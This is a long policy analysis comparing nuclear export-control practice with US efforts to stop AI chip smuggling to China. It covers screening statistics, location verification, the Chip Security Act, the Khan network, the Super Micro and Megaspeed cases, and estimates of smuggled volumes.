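Until China can make enough good chips, its companies have a strong reason to buy foreign ones through intermediaries. Officials have to tell illicit orders from legitimate ones, preferably before the goods leave the country. Nuclear suppliers have done this for decades, but mostly with goods that have few buyers, whereas AI chips have customers in almost every industry.

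### How nuclear suppliers spot a suspicious order

The goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list have almost no ordinary buyers. Only an enrichment plant needs centrifuge rotors, and officials know nearly all the plants that openly use them. When officials receive a licence application, they can check whether the buyer runs one of those plants, whether inspectors visit it and whether the quantity makes sense. An unknown trading company that asks for rotor tubes immediately looks suspicious.

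Dual-use goods are harder to judge. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had equipped much of its secret programme with machine tools, special metals and electronics from Western companies. The trigger list left out many of these goods because ordinary factories used them too. In 1992 the suppliers added a second list of several dozen dual-use items, most of them with a technical threshold. Aluminium, for example, is listed only as tubes or cylinders more than 75 millimetres wide, in alloys that can reach a strength of 460 megapascals, which covers material for a centrifuge but not for window frames.

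A buyer can still order something just below a threshold. Catch-all controls therefore require a licence for any item, listed or not, when the exporter knows or suspects a forbidden use. The United States and Germany introduced such rules in the early 1990s, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group added one to its guidelines in 2004. These rules make the seller responsible for spotting suspicious orders, since officials never see most orders for unlisted goods.

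Sellers can often spot illicit buyers because they know what a normal order looks like. In 2003 a trader in South Africa ordered 200 triggered spark gaps. Hospitals use these fast switches in machines that break up kidney stones, and usually order only a handful, but the switches can also set off a nuclear weapon. An informer had alerted American officials, and the manufacturer helped them by shipping disabled switches, which agents followed towards Pakistan. Leybold, a German maker of vacuum equipment whose products had turned up in Iraq, adopted a policy in the 1990s of putting nonproliferation ahead of sales and began reporting suspicious enquiries.

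For this method to work, the seller must understand the product's uses, and customers' normal orders must be few and predictable. It also helps if the seller can turn away an odd customer without losing much money.

### Seven million chips and a long chain of sellers

The 7 million chips Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025 were 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells, according to Epoch AI. (Huang gave the Blackwell figure as 6 million because he counted the two dies in each chip separately.) At eight chips per server, the Hoppers alone would fill half a million servers.

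Buyers of AI chips include cloud companies, banks, carmakers, drug developers, universities and government laboratories, and many are new. A company with no track record that orders a thousand chips may be a front for a smuggler or one of the many start-ups that rent out computing power. CoreWeave, now one of the largest of these, began in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner, and an export official who treated that odd history as proof of bad intent would have turned away a legitimate customer.

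Nvidia often does not know who will use its chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several routes to the final customer. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia and others from server makers such as Dell, Lenovo or Super Micro. Server makers and chip designers also sell through a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. The manufacturer has the technical knowledge, but a reseller several steps away deals with the customer and earns money only if the sale goes ahead. Huang told the Senate in December 2026 that smuggling happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (AP, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

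Foreign resellers must also obey US export rules, though Washington may struggle to see their records or bring them to court. Nvidia and the server makers are liable for a resale only if they have "knowledge" that the reseller plans to divert the goods. A seller that sees warning signs, such as an order too large for the buyer's business or a server unsuited to the stated location, must ask questions. Sellers also may not "self-blind", for instance by telling staff to discourage customers from discussing what the chips are for.

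These duties formally resemble the nuclear ones, but chip companies have less experience with them. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) notes that they lack the defence industry's long practice in exporting sensitive goods. Caution also costs them more, since refusing a doubtful order for a hundred eight-chip servers means giving up tens of millions of dollars.

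### What a good check does with 100,000 orders

Even an accurate check produces many false alarms when most buyers are honest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that sellers receive 100,000 orders and smugglers will divert 4 per cent of them. A check catches 90 per cent of the diverted orders and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
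| Diverted | 3,600 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Legitimate | 4,800 | 91,200 | 96,000 |
| Total | 8,400 | 91,600 | 100,000 |

More than half the flagged orders are legitimate. In general, if d is the share of orders that smugglers divert, s the share of those that the check catches and f the share of legitimate orders that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are correct = d × s / (d × s + (1 − d) × f).

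The result here is 43 per cent. If smugglers diverted only 1 per cent of orders, it would fall to 15 per cent, even though the check would be just as accurate.

If the same check is applied to a specialised item that attracts 40 orders a year, it flags three or four of them on average, and the chance that any one alarm is correct is still 43 per cent. But officials can investigate all 40 orders, so they hardly need the check. The nuclear advantage in this example comes entirely from the small number of orders.

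Enforcers have to choose which flagged chip orders to investigate. In recent years, the Bureau of Industry and Security has completed somewhat more than 1,000 end-use checks a year, covering every kind of controlled product. If it used 1,000 of those checks on a random selection of the 8,400 flagged orders, it would find about 430 of the 4,000 diverted orders.

The bureau can do better than picking at random. A second check with the same accuracy would leave 3,240 diverted orders and only 240 legitimate ones, so 93 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct. This works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and a front company with convincing papers may well pass both. Investigators can also start with the largest orders, which matter most when the aim is to keep big clusters out of China. Smugglers can split their orders, but that takes time and involves more people who might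 talk. One good case may also expose a network that has placed dozens of orders, a benefit that the table does not include.

### Is there a line between civil and military use?

Officials could screen orders more easily if military users needed a different product. Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has a line between civil and military use and that AI does not.

Historians have replied that governments negotiated the nuclear line. In 1946 a committee advising the US State Department found that work on peaceful atomic energy and work on bombs were for much of their course "interchangeable and interdependent". The line that governments later drew has moved several times and has some odd gaps:

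- The NPT promised its members the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, for jobs such as digging canals, and India called its 1974 test peaceful.
- The standard safeguards agreement lets a state without nuclear weapons withdraw uranium from inspection to fuel a submarine. The legal line therefore separates explosive from non-explosive uses, and some military uses fall on the permitted side.
- In a 2006 deal with the United States, India agreed to class 14 of its 22 power reactors as civil and open them to inspectors. The other eight used much the same technology.

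The historian Gabrielle Hecht shows in *Being Nuclear* that even the meaning of "nuclear" was negotiable. Uranium-producing countries, including South Africa, had a commercial interest in keeping mines and ore mills out of the definition of a nuclear facility.

The negotiators had physical differences to work with, even though the historians are right about where the line came from. An inspector can measure whether uranium is enriched to 4 or 90 per cent, and a reprocessing plant looks nothing like a power station. By contrast, the same H100 may be used to design medicines and plan air strikes in one afternoon, and nothing measurable about the chip shows which it is being used for.

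Governments have therefore based their AI chip controls on buyers, places and quantities. Under the January 2026 rule, exporters must confirm that an H200 buyer in China is not military, and the November rule counts the computing power that Chinese companies use abroad. These limits are no more arbitrary than India's list of reactors, but breaches are harder to see because a civilian company can take on military work without moving any chips. Klyman and Piliero are right about the chips themselves, but governments can still agree on a boundary if they choose one that inspectors can check, such as the size of a cluster or the identity of its users.

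### Following the goods after the sale

The International Atomic Energy Agency does not rely on judging the buyer correctly at the time of sale. It keeps checking the accounts of each plant, which come down to one sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Measurement errors alone can make the result differ from zero, and at a big plant these errors are large. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. Measurements of a flow that size can be accurate to within about 1 per cent, which is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also put seals on containers and cameras in storage rooms to show what has stayed in place between visits.

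In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) proposes that controls on AI chips, like seals, do not have to be unbreakable as long as breaking them leaves a trace. Ansari also points out that export rules assume officials can verify who uses a chip after the sale but provide no means of doing so.

Chips ought to be easier to account for than plutonium. They come in whole units with serial numbers, whereas plutonium accounting can involve weighing powder and estimating how much is stuck in pipes. The difficulty is legal, because no treaty requires data centre owners to report their chips or admit inspectors. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the bureau's records show how many chips exporters have shipped to a customer, but not how many the customer still has. Buyers have no general duty to keep an inventory. The main exception is a scheme for pre-approved foreign data centres,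 which must keep logs and report twice a year.

#### The bureau's resources

The bureau has roughly 500 to 600 staff, and only about a dozen of its officers work abroad checking how buyers use American goods. As late as 2024, one officer covered both Southeast Asia and Australia. Its budget was $191 million in June 2025, according to CNAS. The White House asked for $313 million for the next year, and Congress provided about $235 million. The administration has requested $450 million for 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald still consider too little.

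CNAS puts the enforcement budget at about $55 million a year. Smugglers probably made more than twice that in profit from just three cases that journalists uncovered. Follow-up checks on export licences were already rare before chips became a priority. GAO's *Export Controls*, an audit for Congress, found that between 2000 and 2002 the Commerce Department completed checks on 428 dual-use licences for countries of concern, about 6 per cent of those it had approved.

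#### Inspecting and recalling chips

Inspectors can also mistake fake hardware for real chips. In a 2026 criminal case, prosecutors allege that people connected with Super Micro filled a site with non-working copies of servers that had serial-number stickers, after sending the real ones to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether machines work and look for signs of altered labels. Inspectors can also verify a powered-on chip's identity through a secret key stored inside it, which is much harder to copy than a sticker.

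Video visits are cheaper than in-person ones, but an owner might fake the footage with AI. An auditor can make this harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code.

One proposal, not yet used for export controls, is to call in chips at random for inspection. The bureau would name a few serial numbers, and the owner would have to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. If an owner has diverted a tenth of its chips, the chance that n random requests all miss the diverted ones is 0.9ⁿ, so 22 requests have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. The method would need a central register of who owns which chip, and staff at each embassy who could recognise a fake.

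Random recalls cannot find chips that never appear in the register, just as visits to declared sites missed much of Iraq's programme.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location verification would let a chip show roughly where it is without a visit. Satellite positioning is a poor way to do it, because the signals often cannot penetrate data-centre walls and are easy to fake, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Most proposals measure signal delay instead:

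1. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip an unpredictable number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of a signal's round trip between a server and a chip adds at most 100 kilometres to the possible distance between them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. If the chip responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds over fibre, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away, while Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is more than 1,800 kilometres away. Even over a radio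 link, which is 50% faster, the limit would be 1,500 kilometres.

The cost is small for an industry of this size. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Engineers have built a rough version for the H100, and Nvidia has been developing its own version for Blackwell chips.

#### What the delay cannot show

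A fast reply shows that a chip is near the server, but a slow one shows very little, because the chip may be in China, the network may be busy, or the signal may have taken an indirect route. Smugglers can also add delay to hide where a chip is. Making a distant chip seem close is harder, because no signal can travel faster than light. But ordinary networks are much slower than that, so a practical system has to allow extra time, and a smuggler with an unusually direct cable could use that time to make a chip seem closer than it is. The method is therefore weakest near borders. It also fails if someone takes over a landmark server or copies a chip's secret key.

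A chip can return a signal only when it is running and connected. Huang told senators that computers often sit in boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up, according to AP. A smuggler can divert them then and keep them off the internet afterwards. Officials would see only that a chip was not responding, which also happens when chips break or owners run them on closed networks. If 1 per cent of the 7 million chips were not responding for innocent reasons, investigators would have 70,000 false leads. A register of where each chip belongs is therefore nearly as important as the signal.

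A chip's location also does not identify its user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore may be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This seriously limits the usefulness of location tracking, because Chinese companies already rent a large share of their computing power abroad. The same article calls large-scale real-time tracking infeasible, but that claim is harder to accept now that Nvidia has a working tool.

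CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) finds that signal-delay checks would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs if inspectors can follow up in person, but that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. It also recommends that an independent organisation run the servers, so that no company checks its own customers.

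### Nvidia's objections and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's main public objection has been about security. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill that would require chip tracking, quotes the company's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The group replies that the bill's text cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area. That answers the objection about kill switches, but any new software that listens for outside signals still gives attackers another target. Nvidia also had a commercial worry, because foreign customers may avoid a chip that reports to Washington. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the H20.

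In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, also questioned whether tracking would work, calling the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's technical staff had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

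Nvidia's next move supports Foster. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the company will require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products so that the bureau can audit them. Nvidia announced this three days before Huang's Senate hearing. The requirement covers an important group of buyers but leaves out others, and it puts Nvidia in charge of checking its own customers.

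The Chip Security Act would legally require such checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version unanimously in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip. The department can choose the mechanism, and its options include signal-delay checks and "periodic" on-site audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that owners could prepare for an audit they expect. Rehman has no legal training, but the concern is reasonable, and nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

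Tim Scott endorsed the act alongside the AI Overwatch Act. According to Faisal, his was the last approval it needed to be included in the annual defence bill, which Congress had still not passed on 5 December 2026. Faisal describes the act's requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring". Under the House committee's wording, this requirement would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so it would not cover the millions of chips already in foreign data centres until their owners sold or moved them.

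## Smuggling networks and how much they moved

A.Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network, the best documented, supplied at least three governments before it collapsed in 2003 and 2004. American prosecutors allege that brokers have sent AI servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and perhaps billions, to China. Researchers have tried to estimate how many chips smugglers have moved in total.

### The Khan network

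Khan copied Urenco's designs between 1972 and 1975, while he worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors. He returned to Pakistan with two of the designs and the names of the firms that supplied the parts. A Dutch court convicted him of attempted espionage in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had never properly received the summons.

For about ten years the network only bought equipment, mostly from European firms, for Pakistan's own enrichment plant. In the 1980s Pakistan began replacing its original aluminium centrifuges with a better steel model. That left Khan with surplus parts, a working design and a group of suppliers willing to keep selling.

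By the late 1990s the network had no factory of its own and used outside companies and workshops to make its parts. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, managed the orders and the money, and front companies there received and forwarded parts. German, Swiss, British and Turkish businessmen and engineers provided equipment and advice. A South African workshop built the pipework for Libya's planned enrichment plant. A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, made 14 types of component under a contract worth about $3.5 million. Scomi said it had thought the components were for the oil and gas industry, and the Malaysian police cleared it.

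The figures below for Iran and Libya come from IAEA investigations. The North Korean figure comes from the 2006 memoir of Pervez Musharraf, who was Pakistan's president when the network collapsed.

| Customer | Period | Goods received or ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1987 to late 1990s | Drawings and sample parts, then components for about 500 first-generation centrifuges |
| Libya | 1997 to 2003 | 20 complete first-generation centrifuges and parts for 200 more, an order for 10,000 second-generation machines, and drawings of a warhead |
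| North Korea | Late 1990s to about 2002 | Nearly two dozen centrifuges |

Iran's 500 machines could have done about 400 SWU a year, less than a tenth of the work needed for one bomb. The drawings mattered far more, because they let Iran make thousands of its own machines. Libya wanted a finished plant and ordered 10,000 centrifuges. At roughly 5 SWU a year each, they could have enriched enough uranium for about nine bombs a year. But the parts that arrived were mostly casings and other pieces that do not spin, and Libya never received the rotors, which are the hardest part to make.

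American and British intelligence agencies watched the network for several years before they acted. Urs Tinner, the Swiss engineer who supervised the Malaysian production, later said he had been working for the CIA. In October 2003 the agencies followed a shipment from Malaysia through Dubai onto a German-owned ship, the BBC China. The owner agreed to divert the ship to Taranto in Italy, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts. They missed another container on the ship, which reached Libya the following March.

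Libya's disclosures after the seizure damaged the network more than the seizure itself. Libya was already negotiating with Britain and the United States, and in December 2003 it gave up its weapons programmes. It handed over equipment and documents that exposed its suppliers. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. Musharraf pardoned him but kept him under house arrest for five years. Several countries arrested Khan's associates. Historians still disagree about how much Pakistan's army knew.

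### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the Californian server maker Super Micro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, its co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The company is not a defendant.

The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a Southeast Asian company, unnamed in the indictment, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. The defendants and other brokers allegedly had Chinese customers waiting for the servers. The group also allegedly had thousands of dummy servers and used some of them twice, first for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025 and later for a Commerce Department inspection.

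The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the Southeast Asian company bought. The diversions that prosecutors date precisely are smaller, at least $510 million of servers sent to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion represents about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. At the same ratio, the $510 million would represent about 16,000 chips.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plea is part of a deal with prosecutors and that he will be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro says its current senior leaders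 did not know about the scheme. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not prove the case against Liaw or Chang or establish how many servers reached China.

Prosecutors are bringing other cases. A week before the plea became public, they charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China.

### Megaspeed

The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, is more disputed. The company grew in three years from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming business into one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026).

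#### A change of owner

In October 2023 the United States extended its chip controls to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. Three weeks later, ownership of Megaspeed passed from Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang's holding company to a new company in Singapore. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. McGuire, who cites the New York Times for these dates, adds that it had no customers, no experience of running data centres and only $5.7 million in cash at the end of that year. It then secured a commitment from Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing. Suppliers could ship to it without a licence because it was nominally a Singaporean company.

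The timing is suspicious, but under the rules a legitimate business would have needed a Singaporean owner too. The research group C4ADS (2026) could say only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

#### The missing chips

Between 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia's inspectors found servers containing about 86,000 of them but did not find the other 50,000 or so. If most of the missing chips were the newer Blackwell models, their combined computing power would equal that of 111,000 H100s.

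A gap like this can have innocent causes, such as equipment still in its boxes. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had found the missing hardware in more warehouses, but gave no number. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports two further Bloomberg findings that weaken this explanation. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia also gave US officials a count of the chips its partners had sold to Megaspeed that was 50,000 too low. If the inspectors worked from that count, they could have found every chip on their list and still missed 50,000.

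#### The investigation and the denials

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, federal agents inspected the company in Singapore and interviewed Alice Huang, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the investigation, which is now criminal. Both departments confirmed all this in a joint statement in November 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). Singapore is separately investigating Megaspeed for fraud and for misleading its suppliers.

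Nvidia's ban on Megaspeed did not stop deliveries. Malaysian trade records show that the company imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. McGuire suspects that other Nvidia customers supplied them, possibly Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. The US government restricts sales to Inspur, but it allows sales of AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. The imports reached Malaysia, so they are not evidence of smuggling to China, but they show that a manufacturer's blacklist achieves little when dozens of other companies stock its chips.

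Megaspeed denies diverting any chips. In December 2025 it said that inspections by the Commerce Department, the Malaysian government and Nvidia had found "no evidence of any violations", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports. Comparing a full count with import records could settle much of the dispute, though investigators would want to choose who does the counting.

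*Chinese boss linked to Megaspeed allegedly diverted Nvidia AI chips to China* (Tucker and Richer, 2026) reports a new allegation from 8 December. McGuire already writes as if the diversion were established. The gap in the counts and the odd ownership make diversion plausible, but neither shows where the chips went.

#### Jensen Huang's testimony

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended Megaspeed until late in 2026. On 29 October he said, "We've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one," according to *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026).

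Huang was more cautious before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying he did believe that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". About Megaspeed he said, "It is my belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China." But he also said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed because its staff "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Senators repeatedly asked how many chips Megaspeed had received. McGuire considers this the most important question of the hearings and calls Huang's answers evasive.

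The senators also asked about Huang's personal relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him and has left Megaspeed. American officials reportedly suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, an allegation China's embassy calls a groundless smear. Huang said he had never given her confidential information. The relationship is a reason not to rely on Nvidia alone to count the chips, though it does not show that anyone smuggled them.

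### How many chips reached China?

Seizures are a poor guide to how much is smuggled. Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers worth about $13 million (S$16.7 million) at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that they stopped another shipment in October. Together, the two shipments are worth about 1 per cent of the Super Micro order.

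Public records also cover only a small part of the trade. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, or about $270,000 per shipment, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. To calculate a total, researchers therefore have to estimate the unrecorded trade.

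#### Counting diverted chips

Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate combines two models. One works from the sellers' side, using a database of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), that prosecutors or journalists say went missing in 2024 and 2025. Courts have tested very few of these claims. A plea deal in the Hao Global case supports the claim that the chips reached China, but that case involved only 1,776 chips.

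The model reduces the total for claims that may be false or exaggerated and then scales it up for smuggling that nobody detected:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that is true ÷ share of smuggling detected.

A rough estimate of the total depends heavily on how much smuggling investigators and journalists detect. Counting three-quarters of the Super Micro order, half of Megaspeed's missing chips and all the smaller cases gives about 190,000 H100e. Subtracting a fifth for inaccurate reporting leaves 152,000. If that represents 25 per cent of smuggling, the true total is about 610,000. The total is 1.5 million if the detection rate is 10 per cent, and 190,000 if it is 80 per cent.

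Epoch AI's own simulation draws the detection rate from that range of 10 to 80 per cent. Its median result is 530,000, with a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The central rate of 25 per cent comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators can also uncover years of earlier offences once they catch someone. That rate is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured it for chips.

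Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90 per cent of the H100e in the database. Multiplying the total by four therefore assumes several more undiscovered schemes of that size. Large schemes may be easier to find than small ones, in which case the multiplier is too high.

#### Counting the sellers in China

The other model starts from the buyers' side, multiplying the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors of restricted chips, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have them. Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 vendors that year, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips.

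The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips per vendor, or roughly 118,000 chips in total. Epoch AI estimates that about 18 per cent of smuggled chips bypass the vendors, which raises the figure to 144,000. A few very large sellers could push it higher. With similar assumptions for 2025, the resale model gives a median of 700,000 H100e over the two years, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

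Epoch AI then averages the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model. The combined estimate is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging makes the range narrower than that of either model. The narrower range is justified if the models' errors are independent, but both models rely on some of the same news reports and probably count some of the same chips.

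#### Other estimates

Epoch AI compares its results with those of CNAS and ChinaTalk. The figures in brackets are 90 per cent ranges.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Uses the CNAS estimate | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | No estimate | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | No estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
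| H100e, through 2025 | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The chip counts are closer together than the H100e figures because Epoch AI assumes that half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each counted as more than two H100s, while ChinaTalk assumes a larger share of older chips.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI's resale model follows the CNAS method. The estimates also change a lot in response to news. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e before the Super Micro indictment to 312,000 after it.

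CNAS made one direct check, a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers may exaggerate or several may advertise the same servers.

SemiAnalysis claims that smuggled Nvidia chips in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, enough to run about 1.1 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. That is higher than Epoch AI's median estimate, though chips that arrived during 2026 may account for some of the difference.

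#### A gap in the trade statistics

Customs data offer a check that does not depend on journalists or indictments. Every legal shipment should appear twice, as an export in one country's records and as an import in the other's. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compared these records and found that China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

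Smuggled goods can appear in official Chinese statistics because China does not ban these imports. An importer has no reason to hide them from Chinese customs, and only the declaration in Malaysia has to be false. A case disclosed at the end of November 2026 fits the same route. The Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said that a machine found in Shanghai with banned Nvidia chips had originally gone to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026).

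At the Super Micro ratio of dollars to chips, the missing $3.2 billion would be about 180,000 H100e. This one route would then account for more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate, which makes the lowest estimates less likely. The figure is rough. Chinese import values may include the smugglers' mark-up, in which case the money bought fewer chips. Some servers may contain no restricted chips, and China may record Malaysia as the origin of goods that Malaysia recorded as exports to Singapore or Hong Kong. Freight and insurance also raise import values above export values, but only by a few per cent.

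### Why arrests ended one network and may not end the other

Khan was very hard to replace. A government that wanted to enrich uranium needed a complete design, suppliers who could make about a hundred different parts to fit it, and someone to explain how the machines worked. Khan could offer all of this because he had run a working enrichment programme. When Pakistan removed him and police arrested the people around him, nobody else could sell the same package. But his former customers still had the designs, so Iran's programme continued without him.

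A chip broker needs no such knowledge, because the buyer receives a finished server that works when plugged in. If the police arrest one broker, a customer can try another of the dozens that journalists found. The profits also attract replacements. CNAS mentions an order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip, about twice the normal price. That order was worth about as much as Libya is thought to have spent on Khan's network over six years.

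The nuclear trade was also slow enough for investigators to keep up with it. Khan's suppliers spent years making parts for Libya and never finished, which gave intelligence agencies time to recruit an informant and choose when to act. By contrast, in the Super Micro case, half a billion dollars' worth of servers allegedly reached China in a few weeks. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but the company was still importing thousands of chips in late 2025.

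The buyers' legal position may matter most. Khan's three customers were governments that faced no prosecution at home, but all had joined the NPT and risked inspections, sanctions or an attack if caught breaking it. That risk gave Libya a reason to make a deal, and Libyan documents helped investigators trace the network's suppliers. Epoch AI notes that a Chinese company breaks no Chinese law by buying smuggled servers, and China has never promised other countries that its companies won't buy them. American investigators therefore have to trace the smuggling from the sellers' side, with help from places such as Singapore and Malaysia.

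Arrests can still reduce the number of chips that get through. The biggest known schemes needed billions of dollars, a company that could pass for a real cloud provider, and allegedly a senior insider at a server maker, all of which take time to replace. Epoch AI thinks the recent cases may already have reduced the flow. If most smuggled chips come from a few such schemes, breaking them up could force the trade back to smaller orders, which would help keep the total low. Arrests will achieve much less if small resellers move most of the chips. The database suggests that large schemes dominate, but prosecutors and journalists are also most likely to notice those schemes.

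Large schemes can also give customers remote access to chips instead of smuggling them into China. Alibaba, Megaspeed's main early customer, could use chips over a network while they stayed in Malaysia.

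## Renting computing power from abroad

A Chinese developer can train a model on an American chip without owning it or bringing it to China. For example, an engineer in Hangzhou can log in to a data centre in Malaysia, upload code and training data, and run the chips there for weeks. American rules allow the chips to be in Malaysia, and until November 2026 those rules also allowed the rental.

### What the customer takes home

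A training run produces a file of model weights. Even a trillion-parameter model, at about 1,000 gigabytes, fits on a portable drive and can be downloaded over a 10-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes. Once the customer has a copy, cutting off access to the rented chips does not take the model away. The customer still needs chips to run it, but these can be older, Chinese-made or rented elsewhere.

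Chinese developers who rent computing power abroad have to get their training data to it, and the datasets are often very large. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented Nvidia servers. Chinese restrictions on sending personal data abroad also keep some work in China.

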